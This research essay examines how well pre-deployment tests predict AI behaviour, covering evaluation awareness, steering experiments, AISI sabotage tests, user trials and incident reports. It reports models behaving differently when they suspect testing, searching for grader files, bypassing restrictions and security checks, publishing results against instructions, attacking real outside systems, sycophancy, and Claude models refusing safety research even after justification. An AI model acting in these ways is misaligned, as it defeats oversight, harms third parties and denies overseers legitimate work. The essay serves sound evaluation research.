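Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from production traffic. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test, and another looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about the oversight process. The conventional tests included scheming scenarios from a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, impossible coding tasks, competition mathematics and two of OpenAI's private benchmarks.

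| Measure | Conventional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. In the invented example, a simulation in which the model suspected a test 2.6 times as often as in real use would reduce the multiplicative error from 3.7 to less than 1.1. The comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because GPT-5.2 continued conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. When a new model continues its predecessor's conversations, more of the text might seem out of place.

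The question put to the detector comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), which had already reported the result stated in its title. "Know" may be too strong a word for what the detector does, because its reasoning relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in production came from people informally trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments.

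*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested how well open models detect evaluations, using a controlled set of prompts that varied format and context separately. It scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt looks more test-like to the model than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best model scored only 0.622 on the controlled set. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat prompts to 0.508 on the controlled set, about the same as guessing.

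*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found the same weakness in probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and did not generalize to free-form prompts.

A high detection rate is not alarming by itself, because a model that labels a mathematics problem as an exam question may still solve it exactly as it would for a student. But Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, and more capable models may detect subtler cues.

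### Whether it says so

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, yet it reasoned about being in an alignment test in at most 26.8% of samples from any group of tests. It may have recognised many tests without writing that down, or it may not have considered whether it was being tested until asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking the model cannot settle which explanation is right, because the answer doesn't show what the model had recognised while it worked on the original prompt.

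Developers have begun to check their own tests by looking at how often a model says it is being tested. Reflection AI had another model look for such remarks in Beam's reasoning and answers, both in its in-house safety tests and on prompts from WildChat, which stood in for real use. Beam made these remarks about as often in the safety tests as on the WildChat prompts, except in the jailbreak tests, where it made them more often. This was partly because Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which Reflection AI thinks may be useful. The company warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

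Beam's results elsewhere support the warning that low stated awareness on one set of tests is much weaker evidence about the model in general than about those tests. Of 13 models in a test of DNA design, Beam and another open model, Inkling 1T, were the most active in discussing how their work would be graded and searching their surroundings for information about it. Beam looked for filenames that suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. The searches found nothing useful, and GLM-5.2, which hardly mentioned grading, got a perfect score.

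How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test varied widely between tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that it stated awareness of being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. In sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, it mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives a figure of 60% for Kimi K2.6, from work by the Singapore lab Neo Research, but a single figure like this is hard to compare with results from other tests.

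Instructions also affect whether models show awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on agentic misalignment scenarios, in which a model working as an agent can misbehave to serve its own ends. Most models almost never mentioned being tested. Even capable models stopped showing awareness when the researchers removed instructions that told the models to reflect on their own thinking.

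### What the activations add

A model may notice a test without saying so, but researchers can look for signs of that recognition in its activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier research. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used these pairs to calculate a direction in the model's activations, much as with persona vectors, and measured how far along that direction the activations for each new prompt fell.

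In every model, activations at the best layer separated real WildChat prompts from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers also sampled 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and a judge found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. Prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely to draw a remark about testing. The rank correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models a random direction gave a correlation at least as strong.

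This could mean that models often recognise tests without saying so. It could also mean that the internal measure detects something other than recognition, which is hard to rule out because benchmark questions and WildChat messages differ in format. The direction has some connection with awareness. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "evaluator" end in four of the models, stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But that experiment measured only what the models said about testing, so it doesn't show whether they would behave differently.

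### Why stated belief doesn't establish cause

A simple way to study conduct is to sort a model's answers by whether they mention a test and compare the rates of misbehaviour. Suppose testers run 100 contrived scenarios and 100 plausible ones. The model mentions testing in 50 of the contrived scenarios and 5 of the plausible ones. It misbehaves in 10% of the contrived scenarios and 40% of the plausible ones, and within each group the rate is the same whether or not it mentions testing.

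In this example, awareness of testing has no effect on misconduct, but the contrived scenarios produced both more remarks about testing and less misconduct. Pooling the results therefore makes awareness seem to more than halve misconduct. The model misbehaves in 7 of the 55 runs that mention testing (13%) and in 43 of the 145 others (30%).

The order of events can also mislead, because a model that was about to refuse anyway may give the artificial setting as its reason. A real effect can also look smaller than it is, because runs in which the model noticed the test without saying so are counted in the "unaware" group.

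*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* comes close to holding the scenario fixed by comparing two versions of an open model that share training data and differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Statements of awareness of being tested appeared roughly twice as often in the later version's output. The post cites work by AISI and the company Goodfire which found that stated awareness inflates measured safety. A developer that compared the two versions on a safety benchmark could therefore mistake growing awareness for better behaviour. However, three weeks of training can change many things besides awareness.

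### Changing what the model believes

A better experiment changes whether the model believes it is being tested and keeps the task the same. The simplest way to do this is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether models' own values bias their answers, and first found that answers which mentioned a test were somewhat less biased. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a sentence at the start of every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. Mentions of a test became more common and bias fell greatly in almost all the models.

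This is good evidence that telling a model about a test can change its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about tests that a model has to recognise for itself, because the note about testing may also act as a hint to behave well. Most of the models showed little sign of recognising the test without the note, so the original bias scores may have been fairly accurate.

Models can become more likely to comply with harmful requests when a situation seems artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* presented harmful requests as hypothetical. Signs of evaluation awareness in the models' reasoning became about twice as common, and models switched from refusing to complying about twice as often as the reverse. A control with harmless prompts showed almost no change.

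In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found both patterns by *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations as it runs. They located activations associated with test awareness and steered models towards or away from it. The table shows how often three open models carried out harmful tasks in realistic settings.

| Model | No steering | Steered towards awareness | Steered away from awareness |
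|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it was less aware of being tested, so an ordinary test could greatly understate its risk. The other two models were more compliant when they were aware of being tested, perhaps because they treated the task as only an exercise, so an ordinary test would slightly overstate their risk.

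If steering models away from awareness of being tested accurately showed how they behave in real use, the unsteered test scores would be off by a factor of about 1.3 for QwQ and Distill-Qwen and 2.1 for Qwen3, so no single correction could fix all three. The unsteered test would also rank the models wrongly, because QwQ looks the most dangerous without steering and Qwen3 does once awareness falls. These two models also change places when the tasks are openly hypothetical.

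Steering a model away from awareness of being tested does not reproduce the conditions of real use. The direction added to the model's activations can affect other behavior, and large amounts of it impair the model. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, one model returned empty answers at some settings. Even when the model still works normally, its compliance might change because the direction also represents some other concept.

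Anthropic ran a steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the model's system card. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes it in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic picked out internal features that had become much more active during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When it suppressed some of these features, Sonnet 4.5 said much less often that it was being tested and showed more misaligned behaviour, and its results moved closer to those of the older Claude Sonnet 4.

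Part of the improvement between the two models may therefore have come from recognising tests. This would fit with what Kutasov and colleagues found, that Sonnet 4.5's score on the blackmail test overstated how well it behaved elsewhere. Alternatively, a feature for suspicious content may also help a model notice that a request is wrong, in which case suppressing it would cause misconduct in real use too.

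Awareness of being tested may affect a model's behavior differently depending on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sorted models' remarks about testing by how they framed the test, and found that treating it as a test of capability predicted compliance. This correlation doesn't show that the framing caused the compliance. Such an effect would help explain the other results, though, because a model has a reason to refuse if it expects a test of its conduct and a reason to finish the task if it expects a test of its skill. The paper recommends that testers report how often each framing occurs instead of one overall rate of test awareness.

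### Models trained to act differently in tests

Nobody knows for certain whether a commercial model recognised a particular test or how it would have behaved otherwise. Researchers therefore use a *model organism*, a model they train to have the trait they want to study. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained one to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. They are harmless and easy to count, and their presence shows that the model has treated something as a test. Steering suppressed the type hints during tests, so the model wrote code as it would in deployment.

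In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used the same marker to examine whether models still behave differently in tests when their chain of thought doesn't mention testing. They trained two models to use type hints more often in test-like contexts, then resampled the models' reasoning until no detected mention of testing was left. The larger model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones, and the smaller model used them 65.3 points more often.

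A test that discards every answer mentioning evaluation could still give the wrong rate. In its alignment audits of Beam, Reflection AI dropped any audit that the judge rated as evaluation-aware. This filter removes the clearest cases of evaluation awareness, but Montoya and colleagues show that the remaining cases need not resemble real use.

The researchers trained this habit into their models, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate the gap in commercial models. Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Claude Mythos as a case of evaluation-aware behaviour that left no trace in the chain of thought. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because statements about being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the results would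 have been unreliable.

### The UK sabotage tests

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside a leading AI company and worked on changing or monitoring another AI model.

The researchers built the scenarios by varying four things:

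- the aim of the research, such as reducing self-preservation or, for comparison, improving mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the model being changed was the assistant itself or a different one
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

In these scenarios, models could sabotage the task but were not instructed to. For instance, a model asked to write training data that would make its successor easier to shut down could secretly write poor data.

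AISI built the setting on Petri, in which a language model plays the user and makes up the results of the assistant's commands. In the standard version, the tools could be suspiciously convenient and the results obviously fake. The researchers therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, communicates with the company's servers, and copied the agent's tools and instructions.

To measure the simulator's realism, they summarised tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code and ran them again in the simulator, so that only the setting was artificial. They showed models a real and a simulated record and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage scenarios from the new simulator with ones from standard Petri, it picked the Petri version as more test-like 74% of the time.

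The sabotage scenarios were still easy to tell apart from the staff's ordinary work, and the models often pointed to how sensitive and high-stakes the situations were. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that the simulator mostly removed awareness of being tested that came from the environment, but not awareness that came from the task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario.

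A test can still predict how a model behaves in use when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If a company asked a model to help retrain its successor, the model might suspect a test there too, and *a*ₜ and *a*ᵤ in the formula would be about equal. Souly and colleagues make this argument but note that models probably don't do much of this work yet. The staff's everyday coding was the only real use the institute had to compare with its tests, but it was the wrong comparison for predicting how a model would behave when doing such work.

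The new version of Opus mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, around half of Sonnet 4.5's rates. GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not read its full reasoning. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real, so a mention does not show that a model believed it was being tested.

The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people checked was a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable explanation for doing something less than ideal. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help with the safety research, objecting to its aim, to taking part in their own training, or to making such large changes without human approval.

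The refusals also occurred in real use, though the evidence is two anecdotes and doesn't show how often they happen. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help AISI staff format text that described the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both at first refused to help a researcher with a project that edited transcripts so that models would report being in deployment, and Opus 4.5 still refused after reading a written justification.

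The absence of sabotage makes it unlikely that these models routinely and openly sabotage this kind of work, whatever they believe about their situation. It is only weak evidence against rare sabotage, because open refusals left fewer chances for hidden sabotage and, without a confirmed case to calibrate the grader, nobody knows how many real cases it would miss. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

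A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean runs would rule out sabotage rates above about 1%. But suppose the model would sabotage research only when it did not suspect a test, and it suspected a test in 90% of the runs. Only 30 runs would be informative, and the upper bound on its sabotage rate when it suspects no test would rise to about 10%. To calculate the real bound, testers need to know how often the model suspected a test while it was working. Counting its remarks about being tested probably underestimates this, and asking it afterwards probably overestimates it.

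## User trials and limited releases

Before launch, developers can get some evidence of how a model behaves when doing real work for real users. They can run a user trial or a *limited release*, which gives the model to a small, monitored group first. Because the work is real, there is no test for the model to detect. These are the closest equivalents to a work sample or a job tryout in hiring. Unlike a replay of old conversations, they include users who react to the model's answers, tools with real effects, and tasks that can run for days.

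### Chatbots and medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults one or two written scenarios each, from a set of ten. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

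The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants |
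|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

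When naming conditions, the models failed about 5% of the time on their own, while people using them failed at least 65% of the time, a multiplicative error of about 13. For choosing an action, the error was only about 1.3, mainly because the models were often wrong on their own too. The models' scores without users were also a poor guide to which model to pick. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but its users did not do detectably better than Llama 3's.

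The last column of the table shows that information was lost between participants and models in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

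### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

Bean and colleagues compared the trial's results with the models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the relevant conditions and scored each model on the questions for each scenario. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct.

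In the other test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The researchers fitted a line through the scores for the ten scenarios to see whether real people struggled on the same scenarios as simulated patients. For choosing an action, the slopes were 0.20 to 0.33, so when simulated patients did ten points better on a scenario, real people tended to do two or three points better. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative.

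The correlation between simulated patients' scores and real users' scores may be stronger than the slope of 0.33 suggests. When choosing an action, simulated patients were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, so their scores probably varied much more than real users' scores. If they varied twice as much, the correlation would be 0.66. Simulated patients may therefore have been a fair guide to which scenarios were hard, even though they were a misleading guide to how often people would succeed. Ten scenarios per model are too few to be sure.

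Simulated users can also find faults before real people do. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated users for medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, based on real conversations in each country. Testing with these simulated users reduced the failures that reached real users but did not eliminate them. Real conversations were longer and more varied than simulated ones, and the paper concludes that developers still need to monitor the chatbots after launch.

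The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current ones. Newer models may ask better questions, which could change the results a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests usually begin after the patient has done the hardest part, putting the problem into words. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Participants in the Oxford trial had a written list of symptoms, so real patients might do worse.

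Tests without users can also make models look worse than they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five models the same medical cases as exam-style questions and as messages a patient might write. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam questions and 70.1% with the messages. The study didn't involve real patients either, so it shows that format affects accuracy but not which format better predicts results with people.

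The Oxford trial mainly measured usefulness. Its closest measure of safety was how seriously participants took the symptoms, because someone who stays at home with a brain haemorrhage may die. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were. The models did not significantly worsen this, but the control group was more likely to identify the most serious conditions. Nobody in the trial was ill, so it could not measure injuries or deaths.

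### Clinicians and patients in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, followed real patients. Clinicians used AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. When the signal is red, clinicians must read the advice before continuing, but they still make the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Grading by GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer treatment errors, so a study that relied on it would have reported a considerably larger benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said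 they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The research team included staff from Penda and OpenAI.

As clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered red signals, the share of visits that initially triggered one fell from 45% to 35% during the study. A replay of old notes would not have shown this drop because the notes were already written.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial of almost the same tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and analysed outcomes for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45%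 lower to 8% higher. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than the other, which may explain why the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference.

The quality of the records improved much more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. These ratings did not reliably predict whether patients would recover, at least over two weeks. Most of the patients would probably have recovered anyway, and a modest benefit is still possible.

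The most useful evidence on safety is a review of 1,000 pieces of advice behind red signals. Experts rated 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They also judged that clinicians had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved advice the experts had rated safe. As in Oxford, people often failed to make good use of the model's advice.

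Penda had also audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice. By the 3/*n* rule, that audit could rule out only rates of harmful advice above about 3%. The later figure of 4.2% comes from a different version, a different rating scale and more serious cases, so the two results do not conflict. But a developer could easily have concluded from the clean audit that unsafe advice would be very rare.

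### Code that passes its tests

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) also compares an automatic score with the judgement of the people who would use the result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects, and an automatic grader checks whether a model's code passes a set of tests. METR, an AI evaluation group, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

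Maintainers are not entirely consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of those. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Hiring researchers make a similar correction because supervisors disagree about the same worker. Even after the adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

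Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Automatic tests can also reject correct changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution.

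METR's study is about usefulness. A maintainer who rejects bad code loses some time, but the code does no damage. The result would matter more for safety if a company let an agent change its software without review and relied on the same automatic tests to catch mistakes.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a limited release that uncovered unsafe behaviour. The company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI monitored what the model did and soon saw failures that its existing tests had not captured.

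When this model met a technical restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, it published a result outside the company after the user had told it to share the result only internally. The task's instructions conflicted with the user's by telling entrants to publish, but the model also bypassed a restriction on outside access to do so. In another case, it evaded an automatic security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers.

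Long tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independently of the others. It will take at least one such action in about 1% of ten-step tests and about 63% of thousand-step tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which would make late steps riskier than early ones. A monitor that checks one action at a time may also miss problems, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something the user would never have approved.

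OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. Then it restored limited access.

### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI reports that improving its models' results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. If that holds generally, tests built from incidents would be unusually good predictors. But the company did not publish the test scores or the rate of unwanted actions before and after the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

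It would also be hard to credit the tests with any drop in unwanted actions, because the training, the monitor and the users' view of the work all changed at about the same time. The training may have made the model more careful, the monitor may have stopped it sooner, and employees who had heard about the failures may have given it safer tasks.

One of the account's two pieces of supporting evidence is OpenAI's rerun, with the new safeguards, of a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence about the safeguards rather than about whether the tests predict the model's behaviour. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the improvement. If OpenAI chose cases that the old safeguards had missed, almost any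 different monitor would have caught more of them.

OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tasks the model completed, which OpenAI does not say. If serious failures had previously occurred in one of every 500 long tasks, it would take about 1,500 such tasks without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

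A better check would be to build tests from some of the incidents, set the others aside, and see whether several model versions' test scores predict how often each version misbehaves in later use. The company would need to use the same monitor throughout and report failures per task. I think the claim is plausible, because a test based on a real failure at least contains a situation that can occur. The published evidence is too limited to establish how well such tests predict behavior in use.

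Two later tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the details of a test. After a security incident involving its earlier models, OpenAI built a hacking exercise with a forbidden target, which Astra never attacked. The UK AI Security Institute built another test from cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out that access more explicitly.

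Both tests were based on real incidents and concerned attacks on unauthorised targets, but the attack rate was zero in the first and 12% in the second. A developer with only the first result would have expected no attacks. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, so the 12% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A good score can also reflect training on similar situations, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail test.

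### The costs of learning from real users

A limited release finds failures by letting them happen, which exposes people to them, possibly including people outside the trial. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result its model had published, but other researchers had already seen it and used the method in their own work. That did no obvious damage, but a leaked password or a customer's private data would have been just as hard to take back.

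Researchers can protect participants by making a trial less realistic. The Oxford team used invented scenarios so that nobody would act on bad advice about a real illness, but this also removed the fear and urgency that real patients feel. Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards more realistic conditions only after a model succeeds with invented scenarios. OpenAI now follows a similar sequence inside the company. Astra had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

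Trial users may also differ from later users. OpenAI's employees know more about AI than most customers, and they may notice an odd action sooner or give the model wider access to their systems. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool had fewer mistakes to catch than it might have elsewhere. Users may also approve of a change that is bad for them, as they did in small trials of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

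The most serious limit is the size of the group. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious harm to the tool among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate the tool would cause over 200 serious harms a year. This calculation assumes reviewers would recognise every harm the tool caused. Without that assumption, researchers would have to compare hospital admissions and deaths between the groups, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

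The same rule shows how quickly a developer can expand access. If there are no serious failures in the first *n* tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*. A next stage with *k* times as many tasks could then produce about 3*k* failures, however large the first stage was. That is about six failures if the developer doubles access after each stage without serious failures, and about 300 if it expands access a hundredfold at once. Six bad restaurant recommendations may be acceptable, but even one attack on a hospital's computers is too many, so for failures like that the developer has to rely on evidence from before the release.

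## Incident reports compared with what was known before

After a serious failure, a developer or testing body often investigates and publishes some of what it knew beforehand. Readers can then check for warnings in the training record, documentation, test scores or trials. Three well-documented cases are a flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, four break-ins by Claude models during Anthropic's security tests, and a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. Each case had some warning, but it was faint, and the tests that could have stopped a release did not cover the failure that occurred.

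### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had at launch.

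The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward. People often like answers that agree with them, so someone who read about this reward in the training record might have predicted more flattery, though not how much. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this combined effect.

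OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so a customer who relied on it would not have expected the update to make the model sycophantic. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that the release notes contained too little information.

Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

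The remaining evidence was mixed. In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users in this test seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each model before launch, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

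The A/B test was a realistic trial with real users, but it failed because it measured approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to help judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in the trial by flattering users. Approval can also be short-lived. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

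The problem became clear within about two days of wide use. OpenAI responded by promising to block future launches over such behaviour, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results look good.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models entered outsiders' computer systems without permission. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, built by an outside partner, left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in tests of hacking ability, the models ran without the safeguards that block such work in Anthropic's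 public products.

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copying and deleting user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped | Simulated, until it realised that it was real |
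| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after failing to abandon an impossible task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic identified two failings behind these acts. One was the biased reasoning whose origin it tried to find in Mythos 5's training record. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both behaviors. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for joining a price-fixing scheme after calling the practice unethical. An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for users' login details. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of that model's card, describes an earlier version that accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. It submitted one anyway and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic did not observe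 this in the final version, but that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

A careful reader could therefore have known what kind of failing to expect, but not that it could lead to a break-in at a real company. The overall verdict was more reassuring than the details. Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" in one version of the Mythos 5 system card and "low" in another. Both ratings are too vague for the incidents to disprove.

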